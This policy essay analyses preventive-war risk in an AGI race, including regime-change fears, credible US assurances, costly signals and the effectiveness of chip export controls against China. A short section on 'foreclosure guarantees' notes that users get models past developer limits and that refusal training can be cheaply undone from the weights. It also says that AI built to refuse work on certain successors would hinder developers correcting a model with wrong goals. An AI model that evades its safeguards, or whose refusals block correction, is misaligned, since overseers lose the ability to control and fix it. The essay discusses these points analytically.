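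In this account, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more likely to use force. RAND's crisis exercises offer some support for the idea that such beliefs encourage aggression. Predd and colleagues report that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real leaders, whose cities would be at risk, might be more careful than players in a game.

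The low estimate is for a race to AGI, and a declared policy of regime change would make that race more dangerous. Such a policy would directly raise the fourth variable, because a ruler would see no demand as more excessive than giving up power. The estimate is therefore somewhat reassuring for advocates of restraint, but much less so for interventionists.

### What Beijing says about "colour revolutions"

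Chinese officials, who have long warned of "peaceful evolution", now also speak of "colour revolutions". The term originally described the mostly peaceful uprisings that removed governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Western governments and foundations had funded some of the civic groups involved, and officials in Beijing and Moscow concluded that the West had organised the revolts.

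China's 2015 white paper on military strategy said that hostile forces had "never given up their attempt to instigate a 'color revolution'" in the country. In August 2019 the head of Beijing's office for Hong Kong affairs said the mass protests there had clear features of a colour revolution. In September 2022 Xi Jinping urged the leaders of Russia, India and several Central Asian states to guard against foreign attempts to start such revolutions. China's foreign ministry has published long papers accusing the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that Congress funds, of subversion around the world.

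These texts are imperfect evidence of what China's leaders believe, because blaming foreigners for protests lets the government avoid admitting that its citizens have complaints of their own. But the theme has appeared for many years, in military documents as well as propaganda, and the government has acted on it, including through a law that took effect in 2017 and put foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision. An open Western commitment to displacing the CCP would confirm what these officials have been telling their colleagues, and would make it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue that the United States could tolerate CCP rule.

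### "The Manhattan Trap" and Fearon's reply

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the danger is serious, at least on the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper does not defend either assumption, but argues that if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded.

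A rival could choose one of the more limited attacks that MAIM envisages instead of a full-scale war, hoping that Washington would not risk its own cities by escalating. Having limited options could make an attack more likely, because it would look less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman say Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" give China and Russia clear grounds for fear. They also mention a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

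A rival could steal the technology instead of attacking. Poor American security lets China keep up by spying, which erases the American lead, but excellent security gives China more reason to attack because it cannot keep up. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, which makes it easier to bomb.

Katzke and Futerman see a way out of the race because they regard it as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two figures, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance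 that the other will too. The figures are invented, and a government that expected to gain far more than 2 by racing alone would need to be much more confident that its rival would hold back.

Fearon has since written about AGI, and he doubts the assumption about decisive advantage. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not guarantee safety, since an enemy could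 smuggle bombs into the country.

Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail even if its army is weaker. He notes that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about removing him. If so, Kim would accept more risk to resist regime change than any of them would to impose it.

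The worked example shows why nuclear weapons discourage war. War was worth 5 minus the losses from fighting, and peace was worth at least 1 even to a government facing complete defeat the following year. If the losses exceed 4, that government should not start a war. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses, but a limited cyberattack might cause very few, which is why Katzke and Futerman worry about limited attacks.

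Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it adds that leaders might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see the other side's AI improving itself very quickly.

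Fearon disagrees less with Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* than he seems to. The paper accepts that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it can defeat nuclear deterrence, and Fearon argues that it probably cannot. If he is right, countries have less reason to race for superintelligence or to attack a country that does. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they expect, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still cause a war. The MAIM proposal, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), depends on a similar fear.

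Fearon's argument also applies better to invasion than to subversion. Nuclear weapons can deter a foreign army, but a ruler cannot use them on a crowd in his own capital, and he may not know whether foreigners are behind a coup until it is over. Fearon expects AGI to make campaigns of subversion more effective, but he thinks they would mostly spread distrust and division, and he considers it fanciful that an AI could win over a whole population. Even so, a nuclear arsenal would reassure a ruler less about an AI-assisted revolt than about an invasion.

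### Responses short of war

A threatened government is more likely to take less drastic steps than to start a war, but several of those steps would still make the world more dangerous.

An authoritarian state that fears overthrow could speed up its AI programme and spend less on safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a choice between a normal pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Both countries tend to choose the faster pace when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived dangers. For a ruler who expects to lose power without AGI, those benefits include his own survival, so he will accept a much greater chance of an accident. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that goes ahead with superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it,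 but a 20 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome if it holds back. Their example concerns the US government, but the same reasoning applies to the Chinese government.

The government could also hide its work. Mueller lists concealment, deception, hardening and spare capacity as ways to make a preventive attack look pointless. Hardened sites could calm both sides, but hidden ones would leave foreign intelligence agencies unsure how far the programme had progressed. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks this sort of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main source of danger, because it leads to miscalculation.

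A government that fears overthrow may also build more nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. China has several reasons for this build-up, and fear of American AI is at most one of them. How a government controls its weapons may matter more than how many it has. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. This is a sensible precaution for a ruler who fears assassination, but it means that a false alarm could kill millions of people.

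Threatened governments can also help each other. In 2024, Russia and North Korea signed a treaty agreeing to provide military assistance if either is attacked, and North Korean troops fought for Russia later that year. China and Russia declared their joint opposition to colour revolutions in February 2022. That September, Xi warned against such revolutions in a speech and offered to train 2,000 police and other law enforcement officers from partner countries over five years. A Western campaign against authoritarian governments in general would give them more reason to share surveillance systems and AI models, even where they distrust each other.

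Finally, a frightened government can crack down at home. Less than a year after Beijing likened the Hong Kong protests to a colour revolution, it imposed a national security law under which the police arrested most of the territory's leading opposition politicians. Beijing might have imposed the law anyway, but a government that expects foreigners to recruit its officials and citizens has another reason to buy AI for the police, and to buy it sooner. An early campaign to prevent a regime from entrenching itself could therefore speed up its entrenchment, even if nobody attempted a coup.

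### What rulers learned from Libya, North Korea and Iran

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States and Britain shipped out the nuclear equipment, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions and, in 2006, restored full diplomatic relations with Libya. In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and NATO aircraft intervened under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. The bombing helped the rebels win, and in October they captured and killed him.

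In March 2011, days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of better relations and then attacked it. The same month, Iran's supreme leader, Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. When North Korea tested a bomb in January 2016, its state news agency cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as reasons for keeping nuclear weapons.

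In 2018 American officials made the comparison with Libya more threatening. John Bolton, the national security adviser, proposed Libya's disarmament as a model for North Korea, and Vice President Mike Pence warned that Kim could end up like Gaddafi if he refused a deal. A North Korean vice foreign minister replied with insults, and Trump briefly cancelled his planned meeting with Kim.

North Korea had been working on a bomb for decades and first tested one in 2006, so Gaddafi's overthrow in Libya did not cause it to seek one. Keeping his own nuclear programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Much of his equipment was still in crates, and a bomb would have been of little use against rebels in his own cities, though it might have kept NATO's aircraft away. Fearon points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite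 secure against invasion.

Iran took a middle course, limiting its nuclear programme under a 2015 agreement in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then enriched uranium to near weapons grade but did not build a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Khamenei was killed in the war that began in February 2026.

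A hardliner in Tehran can now say that Khamenei's mistake was to stop short of a weapon, but Iran's experience also supports the view that the unfinished programme invited the attacks. Both interpretations fit Powell's model, because the dangerous time for a government is after it has alarmed its enemies and before it can deter them. During that period, the artillery and missiles North Korea could fire at Seoul gave it some protection.

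Advanced AI could create a similar period. A ruler who believed that AI would soon make him safe would want to get through that period as quickly and quietly as possible. If democracies offered to leave him in power in exchange for limits on his AI, he would remember that Gaddafi's bargain lasted less than eight years.

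## Whether a promise not to overthrow can be believed

A government that wants only to limit a rival's power gains little from its moderation if the rival still expects it to try to overthrow the regime. To calm the rival, the government has to offer an assurance, which is a promise not to harm the rival if the rival complies or holds back. The United States would have to make this promise before it had an overwhelming lead in AI, and the rival would need the promise to hold afterwards.

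In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell of the research institute GovAI and Oliver Guest of IAPS examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to end their existence as states, even if its AI made this easy. They call this act, which rivals fear most, "trampling". They argue that the promise would serve American interests because the country would give up only the option of trampling and would lower the risk of a preventive attack. They do not claim that it is the best way to lower that risk.

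The definition concerns the survival of countries, but rulers care at least as much about their own survival. The CCP would not survive a democratic revolution, even though China would. A pledge to respect China's sovereignty would therefore reassure Beijing only if it plainly covered the party's rule, and few American politicians would want to say publicly that it did.

### Why a sincere promise may fail

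One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest describe is the power shift problem, which is that penalties that look large today may look small beside the gains from dominating the world. A trillion-dollar penalty would deter most governments now, but it might not deter one whose economy AI had made several times larger. A state that no longer needed other countries might also stop caring what they thought of it.

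The type shift problem is that a state's intentions change. Game theorists call a state's hidden characteristics its "type", and their standard models assume it stays fixed. But governments get new leaders, and existing leaders change their minds, perhaps because of the power itself. No American official has ever had power on this scale, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use it.

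In ordinary disputes too, power makes a state's promises harder to believe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a powerful state's threats are more believable than a weak one's, but its promises are less believable because it can easily come back with another demand. Shifting power is one of the situations in which states need assurances to avoid war, according to *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, but it is also when promises are hardest to trust.

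### Four kinds of costly signal

Because anyone can make a promise, political scientists look for signals that cost the sender something. Patell and Guest sort these by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later:

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
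| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that work |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs don't make the promise believable, because an aggressive government would pay them too. Both an aggressive and a restrained government want to avoid an attack while they build their AI, and the aggressive one has more to gain from finishing it. Once it has the advantage, it bears the cost whether or not it keeps its promise, so the cost gives it no reason to hold back. In Patell and Guest's model, any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so the rival can't learn from the payment which kind of government it faces.

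Tying hands and reducible costs can work because both penalize a government for breaking its promise. If the penalty exceeds everything an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise, even that government will keep it. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing whether the government is aggressive.

The penalty for breaking the promise is hard to make large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if he wins, and other countries may be unable to punish him at all. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country that could simply outgrow its rivals might not want to rule them as a tyrant, but they doubt that reputation alone would be enough.

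### A worked example

An appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* shows how changing intentions can undo a promise that the rival believes today. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival and V its loss if the United States trampled it. Let p be the chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive before it has the advantage. Waiting costs the rival p·V on average, and attacking costs it c, so it waits only if

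p ≤ c/V

If V is 100 and c is 10, the rival waits as long as p is at most 10 per cent. If three presidential elections will take place before the advantage arrives, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government that stays aggressive, p is about 14 per cent, so the rival attacks even though it completely believes the current president.

This version assumes that the United States is certain to gain the advantage and that an attack is certain to prevent it. If d is the chance that it would gain the advantage and s is the chance that an attack would stop it, the condition becomes

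p ≤ c/(d·s·V)

Doubt about either makes the rival more patient, as these invented figures show:

| The rival's situation | Highest p at which it waits |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% |
| It can use sabotage that costs it only 2 | 2% |
| War would cost it 60 | 60% |
| It sees a 30% chance of an American advantage | 33% |
| An attack has a 50% chance of success | 20% |
| Both of the last two | 67% |

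Patell and Guest are hopeful that small improvements in trust could be enough to prevent a war, because a rival may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to last only until then. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, which suggests that Beijing does not yet need complete reassurance. But he also thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem on their own.

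The sabotage row is less encouraging, because a government with a cheap and deniable way to damage American data centres might use it even if it was fairly confident of American restraint. Assurances are probably better at preventing open war than at preventing cyberattacks.

### Making trampling impossible

A "foreclosure guarantee" would remove the option of trampling altogether. The United States could build AI without the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them for trampling, no matter who asks. Patell and Guest see four difficulties.

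The first is steering the AI. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and dangerous abilities may appear by themselves as models become more generally capable.

Verification is also hard. A rival would need to know that every powerful American system it knows about is safe, and that no secret ones exist. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests, so a model that passes an inspection may behave differently a week later. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that Washington and Beijing start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased AI can do. This would build some trust, but the locations would also be useful to a saboteur.

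The third difficulty is that an AI that refuses to design weapons could still help invent a sensor or material that improves weapons. Preventing this would mean giving up a great deal of useful science.

Finally, AI helps to build its successors, so each system would have to refuse to work on a new one that lacked the same guarantee. That would make it harder for developers to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to lock bad principles into AI indefinitely, so a method for reassuring dictators might help them entrench themselves.

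### What Washington could do

No complete guarantee is possible yet, so Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy would let each new administration repeat the promise and find out whether rivals believed it. Verbal assurances are easy to give and so prove little, but diplomats could use the same meetings to negotiate stronger commitments.

American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect that sovereignty in the UN Charter. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and in his interview with Amodei, Patel pointed out that people at the company can change it at any time. Amodei replied that publishing it lets outsiders criticise it and compare it with other companies' versions. He also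 mentioned, without endorsing it, a possible law requiring every such constitution to begin with the same section, which would override the rest.

A sovereignty clause in a section like that would be hard to remove without anyone noticing. But a model that followed it should refuse to help with the covert work that Amodei supports against autocracies. Limits built into chips might be harder to evade than a written rule, though the technology could take several years to develop.

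The institutional measures are more conventional. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and agencies could audit any model whose safeguards they had removed. The Pentagon could stop limiting knowledge of AI-derived weapons to a few members of Congress.

Congress could also require presidents to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within a few hours.

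Covert action probably matters more to Beijing, because it fears colour revolutions. A president can limit advance notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, or report it late. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions. They also warn that new rules about AI weapons could alarm rivals by leading them to think such weapons are coming.

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would put American property at risk. In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold valuable assets, which the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break it, so Patell and Guest suggest keeping chips abroad permanently while Americans use them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. This plan depends on a foreign government's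 power to seize a data centre, which Amodei regards as a danger.

Escrow is still subject to the power shift problem, because AI could make the chips seem trivial or help the United States take them back by force. One suggestion is to hold historical artefacts in escrow instead, since they do not become more plentiful as an economy grows.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and a mechanism that would disable important American assets after an American first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran agreement, which could restore UN sanctions automatically, but it threatened the weaker party, while these proposals would bind the stronger one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

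### The assurance dilemma

Democracies that limit an authoritarian state will usually both threaten and reassure it. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threats more believable make its promise to spare a compliant target less believable. A target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give in. American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Pauly also found that US National Security Strategy documents contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

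Targets may doubt an assurance because they face many demands backed by the same punishment, because several opponents can each punish them, or because they fear that a concession will reveal secrets and invite new demands. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, Pauly gives the example of South Africa, which refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. By contrast, Iran accepted nuclear limits in 2015 after the Obama administration separated them from its demands about Iran's missiles and foreign policy.

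The Cuban missile crisis shows that a promise not to overthrow a government can matter a great deal. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and he secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Pauly cites evidence from Russian archives that Nikita Khrushchev was ready to accept the pledge without the withdrawal from Turkey. The United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War, although the CIA kept plotting against Fidel Castro for some years.

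By the same reasoning, Washington should not use chip controls to punish China for its AI programme, trade practices, human rights record and pressure on Taiwan all at once, because Beijing would gain nothing by conceding on AI alone. Washington should also drop any demand for regime change. Pauly accepts that dropping this demand makes agreement easier partly because the target has less to concede, so the success of such bargains does not prove that assurances caused them. His main evidence also comes from four nuclear programmes in countries much weaker than China. Still, he shows that an assurance need not be perfect, because a target facing severe punishment will accept some risk of betrayal.

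### What rivals have heard and seen

Remarks like Amodei's about autocracy becoming unacceptable make an assurance harder to believe, even though he is not an official and did not commit himself to the idea. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power. Such readers could easily treat statements by the head of a company that supplies American intelligence agencies as evidence of American intentions.

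Washington's own conduct is much stronger evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* is dated 23 February 2026, seven weeks after American forces seized Maduro and five days before the attack that killed Khamenei. Those two events have considerably weakened any reputation for restraint the United States had.

Changes of government add to the doubt. The bargain with Gaddafi and the nuclear deal with Iran each collapsed after the president who made it left office. Sometimes one administration contradicts itself. In 2017 two of Trump's cabinet members wrote that the United States had no interest in regime change in North Korea, while Trump tweeted that the United States was "locked and loaded". *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* quotes a North Korean official who could not understand how the cabinet members could contradict the president so clearly.

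The United States can point out that it has lived with a Communist government in Beijing since 1949 and has had full diplomatic relations with it since 1979. But Chinese leaders may think their nuclear weapons kept them safe and American goodwill had little to do with it. If they also fear that AI will make those weapons useless, this record will not reassure them much.

### Could an authoritarian state make the same promise?

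Democracies would want a promise from China in return, because China could overpower them too if it had the best AI. Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would apply to other countries.

Some of the proposed measures would mean little in China. The CCP controls the legislature, the courts and the press, so few people could punish a leader for breaking his word, and he could have a model specification rewritten overnight. Outsiders would also find it harder to rule out secret AI projects in a closed society. They can test the many models that Chinese companies publish, but a government planning an attack would be very unlikely to publish the model it meant to use.

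An authoritarian government does have one advantage in making its promises believable. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* suggests that elections and large swings between parties may make a democracy's assurances less believable. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and a promise from him would not have to survive a change of party every few years. But it would depend heavily on his intentions, and his successor might feel free to ignore it.

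Cebul and colleagues tested whether Americans would believe a Chinese promise. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 people a fictional crisis set in 2025. In it, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers also varied which country was militarily stronger in the region.

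A record of keeping the agreement raised average confidence in the promise from about 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is still close to the middle. It also made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Chinese military superiority reduced confidence by about 0.2. The participants were ordinary citizens judging a dispute over small islands, and officials deciding whether to trust China with overwhelming AI would probably be harder to convince.

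China's record is mixed. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has kept that promise. In 2015 Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but within three years there were reports of Chinese missiles there. Other authoritarian governments have done worse. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, but his troops were in Prague less than six months later. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

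Reducible costs look like the best option for a government with a poor record, because they do not depend on voters or newspapers to punish a broken promise. China could keep some of its compute in a neutral country, for example, but it is already short of advanced chips and badly needs that compute. If Cebul and colleagues are right that weakness makes promises more believable, this shortage makes a Chinese promise easier to trust now than it would be if China took the lead.

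## Whether limits can hold, and the instability they cause

Neither side can fully trust the other's promises, so advocates of restraint mostly want to keep authoritarian states weaker, mainly by denying them compute. China is the hardest test of this approach because its companies already build very good models and want far more chips than they can get.

### How the controls work

Developers train and run large models on thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Three firms in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chips with data. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells those. American export law covers many foreign products that contain or depend on American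 technology, so the US government can restrict most of this supply chain.

Denying China chips takes effect quickly, but smugglers can move chips in ordinary servers. Denying it chipmaking tools is harder to evade, because an extreme ultraviolet machine is about the size of a bus and needs constant service from its maker. But this takes years to matter, since it works by stopping China from making good chips of its own. Chinese chipmakers currently use an older kind of machine, which can produce fairly advanced chips but with more steps and more waste. Anthropic wants the US government to restrict those older machines and their maintenance more tightly as well.

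### The rules in late 2026

The United States has tightened these controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened them. The default at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had been to refuse licenses for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip one generation behind the best. BIS now considers these sales case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must have an independent American laboratory test the chips and must disclose certain remote users, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

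In November the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, even outside China, but could generally rent them from a foreign owner without one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply a significant volume of compute to a company headquartered in China.

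Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips developers use to train a frontier model. Operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

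The rule has gaps. It exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media use, and BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so it may approve some. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip analysts of that name, reports that customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since November. The rule has alarmed the industry, but it is too new to have had much effect on Chinese models.

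### How much compute China has

Anthropic's policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The figures appear to come from a December 2025 comparison of the two companies' product plans by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls. Such an estimate multiplies the number of chips each company should make by each chip's peak performance, so it depends on forecasts of Huawei's output, which Huawei does not publish.

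The percentage is a poor measure of how much China can do with its chips. If Nvidia tripled its output while Huawei raised its own by half, Huawei's share would fall from 4 to 2 per cent even though China would have more compute. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and Google and Amazon, which make chips for American developers.

Anthropic also cites a single study's forecast that the United States would have roughly eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. The forecast applies only if Washington strengthens its restrictions, so it isn't evidence that the present policy works.

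Neither figure includes what China gets from abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. He thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, illustrates both routes. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. In another case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In a third, sources described shipments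 of about 240,000 banned chips.

*No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about a million chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The number comes from the firm's own model of where chips go, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Publicly known cases would account for perhaps half of the total at most.

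Smuggling on this scale means many chips get past the controls. It also suggests that the controls matter, because buyers would not pay smugglers for chips that Huawei could replace. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say compute is one of their main constraints. If Grunewald is right, enforcement could halve the supply, but only slowly, because the smuggled chips already in China will keep working for years.

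### Copying models through their outputs

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets laboratories benefit from American chips without having them. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of collecting its models' answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

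American companies can block suspicious accounts, but they cannot sell a model to the public and also hide its answers. A rival can therefore train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation. The rival still needs chips to train and run that model, and distillation is better for staying close behind the leader than for overtaking it.

Anthropic argues that Chinese models are close to American ones only because of talent, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of China's progress depends on these factors. *Red Lines*, by Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026), provides some evidence against Anthropic's explanation. It describes GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February that is compatible with Huawei chips and scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. If the new rules cut off rented compute and the gap between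 the two countries then widens, Anthropic's explanation will be much more plausible.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI, in May 2026. He complains that transformative AI always seems to be two years away. Amodei had warned in January 2025 that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper was about 2028.

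The dates have moved less than Ding suggests. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. The paper expects such AI to "have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with that forecast. Still, Anthropic sees a brief window every year, so it should expect some doubt about the latest one.

Ding's more important objection is that general-purpose technologies spread slowly after they are invented, as he found by studying more than ten of them, including electricity. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that organisations have to change before they can use a technology well, and that China is rather poor at this. Chinese businesses,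 for instance, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

Slow diffusion of AI would weaken the case for chip controls. The controls delay China now, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry and become immune to later controls. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, that delay is worth less and China's new industry matters more.

He also denies that the only options are an American lead and authoritarian dominance. China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet spread without bringing democracy to Russia or Iran.

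One of Ding's readers replied that Ding barely considers AI that speeds up AI research. The evidence for such a speed-up has since grown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

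The reply is stronger against Ding's doubts about timing than against his history of diffusion. A laboratory can improve its models quickly while an army takes years to reorganise around them. But some uses need little reorganisation. For example, a ministry that already collects people's messages could replace its search software in an afternoon.

### What chips can deny when algorithms improve

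Anthropic now puts more emphasis on algorithms as a source of AI progress. In May it wrote that most gains had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

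Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive Claude models had almost the same result from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because the company had improved the later stage, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

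A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within China's reach. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, the 40,000 H200s that China has received under licence could complete the run in about 72 days, if one company had them all in one place. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that figures this low undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing sites. Another user replied that the figure covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest ones probably used more.

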